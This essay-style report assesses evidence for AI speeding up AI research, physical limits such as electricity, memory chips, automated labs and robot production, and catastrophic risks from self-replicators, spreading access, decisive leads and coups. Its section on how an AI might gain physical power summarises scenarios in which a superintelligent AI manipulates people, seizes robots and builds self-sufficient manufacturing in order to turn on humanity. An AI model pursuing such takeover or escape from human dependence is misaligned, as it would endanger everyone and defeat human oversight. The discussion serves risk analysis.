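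Cunningham and colleagues estimated the return from reports by Anthropic's engineers, who said Claude made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points. Since 4^(1/16) is 1.09, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably exaggerated, so the true return could be lower, but they also think it is rising. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

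Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They rely on historical estimates that each doubling of research effort brings between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings in the quality of AI software. If these returns continued after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else ran short, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. However, they also report limited data suggesting that software progress could not explode by itself if experiments need proportionally more computing as AI models grow.

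More recent evidence comes from METR researchers who worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they found Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months.

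This is the strongest evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders cannot check most of it, because Anthropic removed much of the key data before publication. Zvi, who finds the result alarming, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks. A doubled pace also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. If AI made researchers twice as productive but never raised their productivity further, the pace would double once and stay there.

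### Electricity and memory chips

Even the software loop depends on physical supplies. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency. If that doubled every year, after about six years data centres would need as much electricity as the whole world now generates. Computers will become more efficient, but power stations and grid connections take years to build. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

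AI chips also need very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from three companies: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Micron has said this memory takes about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less capacity to make memory for phones and laptops. Early in 2026, the market research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary memory to nearly double within one quarter. High prices give manufacturers a strong reason to expand, but a new memory factory takes years to plan, build and equip.

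### Laboratories run by software

Automated laboratories are the most direct test of whether AI can speed up experiments. In 2020, researchers at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot had done 688 experiments in eight days, while software used the earlier results to choose each new batch of recipes. The goal was a material that uses light to make hydrogen from water, and the robot found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with.

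The best-known claim came from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets were materials that computers had predicted but nobody had reported making, and an X-ray instrument measured what the robots produced.

Leeman and colleagues, including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, examined the results in 2024 and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two thirds of its successes were probably known compounds. The software had predicted crystals in which each kind of atom occupies its own fixed positions. In the real powders, different atoms probably shared positions at random, a common kind of disorder. The X-ray analysis failed to distinguish the ordered crystals from the disordered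 ones.

The robots ran for 17 days and produced solid materials faster than any person could. The weak point was judging what they had made. Misread results can also lead to further mistakes more quickly in an automated laboratory than in a slower one, because the software uses each result to choose the next experiment.

AI-designed materials have had similar problems. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had predicted 381,000 new stable crystals. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in *Nature* in 2025, designs materials with chosen properties. In one test, the target was a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and the synthesized compound measured 169, which is fairly close. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt objected that it was a known compound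 from the 1970s and that its atoms were again disordered.

Results are better when success is easy to measure. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026 that the language model GPT-5 had designed recipes for producing a protein without living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 of them over six rounds, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40 per cent. Because the tests in each round ran in parallel, the laboratory had to wait for results only six times. But the work only made a known process cheaper, and both companies have a commercial interest in the result.

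A laboratory can also determine clearly, within weeks, whether a designed protein attaches to its target. This probably helps explain why AI has done more for proteins than for crystals, where even identifying the product can be difficult.

Credit for a discovery is harder to settle. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the episode suggests that AI can contribute to a long human project, but gives little reason to think it can replace one.

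### Robots outside the laboratory

General-purpose robots would have to do most of the work in an industrial explosion. Factory robots are already becoming more adaptable. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* reports that machines that once did a single job can now switch to another after a small change in their code, and that their prices have fallen sharply.

Humanoid robots have a much shorter record. The robot maker Figure reported in 2025 that its robots had worked at a BMW factory in South Carolina for about 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts, or about 72 an hour. This work is useful, but it is one repetitive task in a place designed for it.

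Homes are a better test of range because no two are alike. In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model on simple chores, such as tidying kitchens and bedrooms, in homes the robot had never seen. After training in about 100 different places, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained in that home, though it still made mistakes. Coping with an unfamiliar place is part of what the general reading of the capability definition requires, and older factory robots could not do it.

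Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output has been doubling every six months. The supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement at a joint, currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. At the present pace, manufacturers would reach that limit in two and a half years, though Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise it. Averaged across all types of robot, production doubles about every three years.

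The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024. About 4.7 million were in operation, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate the stock takes eight years to double, while Davidson and Hadshar's robot factories would double every year.

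## Catastrophic risks before and after the threshold

A technology that can build nearly anything can also destroy nearly anything, no matter who controls it. Destruction is usually easier than construction because it takes less precision and far fewer skills. For example, almost any hard blow will stop a watch, but very few arrangements of its parts will keep time. People could therefore gain the power to do catastrophic damage long before their technology reaches the capability threshold.

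Such a catastrophe could happen in three ways. People could deliberately misuse the technology in a war or a terrorist attack. They could cause an accident while doing something they thought was harmless. Or machines could pursue goals of their own by physical means. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, imagines a superintelligent machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and responds by turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The outcome would closely resemble Kurzweil's saturation.

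Careful engineering can prevent accidents, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to do harm, and keeping equipment away from criminals doesn't help if the machine has a dangerous goal. These kinds of risk can overlap. States keep nuclear weapons deliberately, but Bostrom points out that large arsenals on high alert always carry some risk of accidental war. He adds that people learned to manage car crashes and epidemics by trial and error, but cannot manage risks of this size that way, because a catastrophe that ended civilisation would leave nobody to learn from it.

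### Runaway replicators

The best-known fear about molecular manufacturing is that self-replicating machines might escape and multiply. Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that tough artificial bacteria able to eat almost anything could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He compared them to the first transistorised computers, which beat the best vacuum-tube machines because they used better components. The scenario became known as "grey goo", a name meant to suggest that the replicators could outcompete living things and still be worthless, though they need not be grey or gooey.

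Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much wider audience in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* in April 2000. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are more dangerous than earlier weapons because their products can copy themselves, while a bomb explodes only once. He also thought that small groups could misuse these technologies, since they would need knowledge rather than rare materials or huge factories. He proposed giving up the most dangerous research.

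In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast tiny machines that copy themselves by consuming living matter could spread. He put the shortest plausible copying time at about 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them down, they could convert the carbon in all living things in about two hours. But rearranging molecules gives off heat, which the Earth would have to radiate away.

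Freitas assumed that each kilogram of new replicators would release about 100 million joules. On his figures, the final doubling would release up to 5 × 10²³ joules. An Earth 4 degrees warmer would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more, so it would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months, to lose the heat from that doubling. Faster replicators would make the planet hotter, and satellites would detect them sooner. Very slow ones would be harder to see from space, but new plant growth could replace some of what they consumed.

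The 20-month figure depends on the replicators wasting a lot of energy. If they released a thousandth as much heat, the time would fall to about 14 hours, though Freitas knew of no design that efficient. McCluskey objected that destruction might spread about ten times faster than the heat calculation suggests. He thought the limit should depend on the least energy needed to disable living things, rather than the energy needed to convert them. He also doubted that detection would be the hardest part. He compared the problem to AIDS and to wildfires, and people often can't put out a wildfire even when they know exactly where it is.

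In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturing doesn't require free-living replicators. Drexler explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, a 2004 article in Times Higher Education, that systems that don't copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient. A desktop factory could make the parts for another factory without being able to move or find its own raw materials. It would stop when people stopped supplying power, refined chemicals and instructions. In the same article, Drexler called grey goo "an obsolete distraction", although he still thought that advanced nanotechnology raised serious concerns.

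This removes most of the worry about accidents, because an engineer would have to work hard to build a machine that could survive in the wild and would have no commercial reason to do so. Bostrom lists further precautions, such as making replicators depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature, or designing them so that almost any mutation stops them from working. Someone who wanted to cause harm would leave these precautions out, so the remaining worry is deliberate misuse, which matters only if molecular manufacturing turns out to be feasible.

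Bostrom thinks that a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than an effective defence, which would leave a period of vulnerability before the defence was ready. Freitas is more optimistic. He argues that defenders could prepare in advance, that they wouldn't have to spend effort on copying themselves, and that disabling a complicated machine takes fewer resources than building one. The last point reverses the watch example, because here the defender is the one breaking the complicated machine. However, this advantage only helps if the defenders find the replicators before the damage is done.

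### When more people can cause a catastrophe

Misuse also becomes more likely as more people gain access to a dangerous technology. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, built a model of this. Suppose that n actors, which could be people, companies or governments, each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The probability of at least one catastrophe within T years is

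1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

If each of 100 actors has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the cumulative risk reaches 10 per cent after about 105 years and 95 per cent after about 3,000 years.

Shovelain and Turchin then let the number of actors grow exponentially, because technology gets cheaper and more people can afford it. From the distribution of wealth in the United States, they estimate that halving a price triples the number of possible buyers. Suppose more cautiously that the number of actors doubles every two years, starting from the same 100. The yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles with the number of actors, so the chance of surviving T years is about

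exp[−0.0029(2^(T/2) − 1)]

The risk now reaches 10 per cent after 10.5 years and 95 per cent after 20. Most of the danger falls within one decade, which Shovelain and Turchin call the "dangerous decade".

They describe the probability of catastrophe as growing at least double exponentially. Strictly, the chance of survival falls double exponentially, because its exponent contains another exponential. While the risk is still small, it grows only about as fast as the number of actors.

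Their unfinished draft also contains a mistaken formula, which multiplies the latest number of actors by all the years that have passed, as though there had been that many from the beginning. In their example, this gives a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe after 20 years, whereas adding up the risk as it accumulates gives about 36 per cent. But the corrected curve reaches 99 per cent less than five years later, because the number of actors grows so quickly. For the same reason, the result isn't very sensitive to p. In the example with 100 actors, making each a tenth as dangerous delays the curve by less than seven years.

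The model is much more sensitive to how p changes over time. Shovelain and Turchin expect p to rise because each actor's technology becomes more powerful. They leave out the possibility that better defences make it fall. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe when the model starts with the same 100 actors.

| Assumption | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
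| The number of actors stays the same | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| The number doubles every two years | 1.3% | 8.6% | 95% |
| The number and the danger from each both double every two years | 4.4% | 77% | Over 99.9% |
| The number doubles every two years and the danger from each halves every two years | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| The number doubles every two years and the danger from each halves every year | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

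If defence improves as fast as the number of actors grows, the yearly risk stays constant. If defence improves faster, the total risk never exceeds 0.3 per cent. So exponential growth in ability doesn't imply a catastrophe unless attack outpaces defence.

Shovelain and Turchin's own comparison with computer viruses illustrates this. About one new virus appeared each year in the early 1980s, and by the 2010s people were producing a million pieces of malicious software a day. Computers still work because security improved too. This is only partly reassuring, since people can repair a network after a successful attack, and they had decades of small attacks to learn from.

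Dangerous technology can also spread slowly. The number of countries with nuclear weapons rose from one to nine in about 80 years, doubling about every 25 years. If the number of actors in the example grew by 3 per cent a year, close to the rate at which many physical technologies have improved, the rise from 10 to 95 per cent would take about a century instead of a decade. People who buy the equipment also need to know how to use it, although artificial intelligence could make that expert knowledge much easier to get.

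The model weakens the exponential argument, because premise 4 requires growth to continue until technology reaches the threshold. Suppose technology becomes dangerous ten doublings before it crosses the threshold, and each doubling takes two years. Actors would then have 20 years to cause a catastrophe, and the second row of the table gives a 95 per cent chance that one of them would do so before technology crosses the threshold.

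Shovelain and Turchin suggest that a smaller catastrophe, one that did not kill everyone, might also halt technological growth before anyone could cause something worse. They cite an estimate that smaller catastrophes are two to three times as likely as larger ones. But if the number of actors rose fast enough, many smaller catastrophes could happen at once and together be as bad as a global one. In a later note on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of their draft, Turchin wrote that he now thought the risks from AI and from warfare with billions of drones outweighed the other risks, but that the main idea about fast-growing risk still held.

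### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion without using a growth curve. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People haven't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and they would have no way to uninvent it if they did.

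His main example is a counterfactual about nuclear weapons. They require materials that are very hard to produce, but nobody could be sure of this before physicists had worked out the details. If anyone could have made an equally destructive weapon from ordinary materials, cities might not have survived for long.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent their citizens from doing things almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones. He counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation, so the hypothesis covers much more than extinction.

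Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. Anyone could say the same about almost any unknown danger, and an urn doesn't show what is left inside. But the capability definition strengthens his argument, because a technology that has crossed the threshold has in effect drawn nearly every ball that involves making something. If any of them is black, people's safety will depend entirely on their ability to prevent its use.

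### A decisive lead

Reducing the number of actors makes misuse by small groups less likely, but it could let one actor dominate the rest. Drexler warned in 1986 that the first state with replicating assemblers "could rapidly create a decisive military force". Such a state could copy existing weapons in better materials and build others that its engineers had designed in advance. Bostrom later called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one large enough for its holder to take control of the world.

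The size of the lead depends on how fast production grows. If two rivals both double their output every T months and one starts L months earlier, the leader stays ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T)

A leader six months ahead would have only 1.4 times its rival's output if output doubled every year, but 64 times if it doubled every month and about 67 million times if it doubled every week. The argument for a decisive lead is therefore strong for Drexler's assemblers, which could become abundant within days, and much weaker for ordinary factories run by robots.

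There are other reasons for doubt. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't take over the world, although it had few bombs at first and may not have wanted to. Spies can shorten a lead, and a rival that already has nuclear weapons can threaten to use them. Such threats could themselves be dangerous, though. Bostrom cites an argument that molecular manufacturing would give rivals stronger reasons than nuclear weapons did to build up their forces and to attack first in a crisis.

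Drexler also worried about what a government might do to its own people. Rulers have always needed workers and soldiers, which gives the public some power over them. With assemblers and advanced AI, a state could prosper without most of its population. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) similarly argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that coups usually need the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse, but that a small group with enough loyal AI systems and robots might not need it. This danger, too, could arrive before the capability threshold, since replacing soldiers and officials doesn't require a machine that can do every physical task.

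### How an AI might gain physical power

A superintelligent machine with harmful goals would need a way to act on the world, and recent writers disagree about how it would get one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it could begin by working through people and eventually build its own molecular machinery. Like Drexler, they treat living cells as proof that such machinery is possible. They don't think their conclusion depends on this route, just as a chess player can expect to lose to a much stronger program without knowing which moves it will make.

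*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), gives ordinary robots a much larger role. In one of its two endings, competing governments let AI systems direct the construction of robot factories in special economic zones. The systems turn on people only once the robots can keep the economy running. Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion also relies on robots before nanotechnology.

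Other writers leave nanotechnology out. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI systems could take over existing robots or speed up the development of new ones. He also thinks they might not need bodies, because people already do much for others they have never met. The RAND Corporation's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) examines nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate damage to the climate. It concludes that human extinction would be immensely difficult to cause but can't be ruled out. Among other things, an AI would need to control physical systems and survive without people to maintain it.

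That last requirement is a form of closure. An AI that depended on people for even 1 per cent of its spare parts would eventually stop working without them, so it would have a reason to keep some of them alive and cooperative. A compact molecular manufacturing system that made all its own parts could remove this dependence much faster than an economy of mines, chip factories and power stations could.

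Most of the disagreement about nanotechnology is about how much a very intelligent machine could work out without experiments. If it could design reliable molecular machines mainly by reasoning and simulation, it might not need to wait for a robot economy. If it needed many rounds of slow tests, it would have to obtain laboratories and workers first, and people would have more opportunities to notice. Present evidence suggests that most materials would require such tests, since even the best protein designers still have to test their designs, but this evidence comes from systems far weaker than the ones in these scenarios.

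Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the whole approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that intelligence alone doesn't give a system power, which they define as the ability to change its environment, and that people can decide how much power to give it. This distinction between intelligence and power is useful, and close to the one between superintelligence and the capability threshold. However, their argument is less reassuring if companies and armies have strong reasons to hand over control, as they do in *AI 2027*.

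### Defences, controls and delay

One proposal is to develop defences before the dangerous technology arrives. Freitas recommended watching the Earth's surface with infrared satellites and starting a long research programme on ways to stop replicators. This addresses the weakness in Turchin's model, because a defence that improves fast enough keeps the risk low. But Joy feared that a worldwide shield of defensive nanorobots might itself malfunction and attack living things, much as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body.

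Governments could instead control key materials and equipment. This has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, which need rare isotopes and large, easily identified plants. Such controls would be harder to apply to molecular manufacturing, because replicators could be made of common elements. They are more practical for artificial intelligence at present, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and memory. In biology, suppliers of synthetic DNA can check what their customers order.

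Shovelain and Turchin propose a much broader system that would license a limited number of actors and cover the whole world. They suggest that a strengthened United Nations or a superintelligent AI might run it, though they acknowledge that creating such an AI would carry serious risks. Bostrom also considers whether worldwide surveillance could protect a vulnerable world. Both ideas reduce the risk from many small actors by concentrating power in a single large one. A government able to monitor everyone might prevent terrorism, but it could also become the oppressive state Drexler feared, and nobody else would have the power to remove it.

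The third proposal is to slow or stop development. Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building free-living replicators from non-biological parts, while allowing computer simulations to continue. Freitas and Merkle oppose a general ban on molecular nanotechnology. They expect such a ban to fail, and to hold back irresponsible groups less than the responsible ones that would otherwise develop defences. The two positions are compatible, because a narrow ban on machines with no legitimate use would block very little useful work. The case against a general ban depends on how well governments could enforce it. A delay would give defenders more time if everyone observed it, but if only careful people did, someone else would take the lead.

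Some critics object that this discussion draws effort away from present dangers. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology, warned that people have limited concern for long-term problems and shouldn't waste it on illusory ones. To the institute, accidents seemed manageable, and in another chapter it called abuse "the far greater problem". Drexler later complained that talk of grey goo had distracted people from strategic competition between countries.

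The objection is strongest against measures with only one use. A shield against free-living nanorobots would protect people from machines that nobody can build, and the money could go to hospitals instead. The objection is much weaker against faster vaccine production, better laboratory security or limits on what AI systems can control, because these would reduce risks that people face now, even if technology never came near the threshold.
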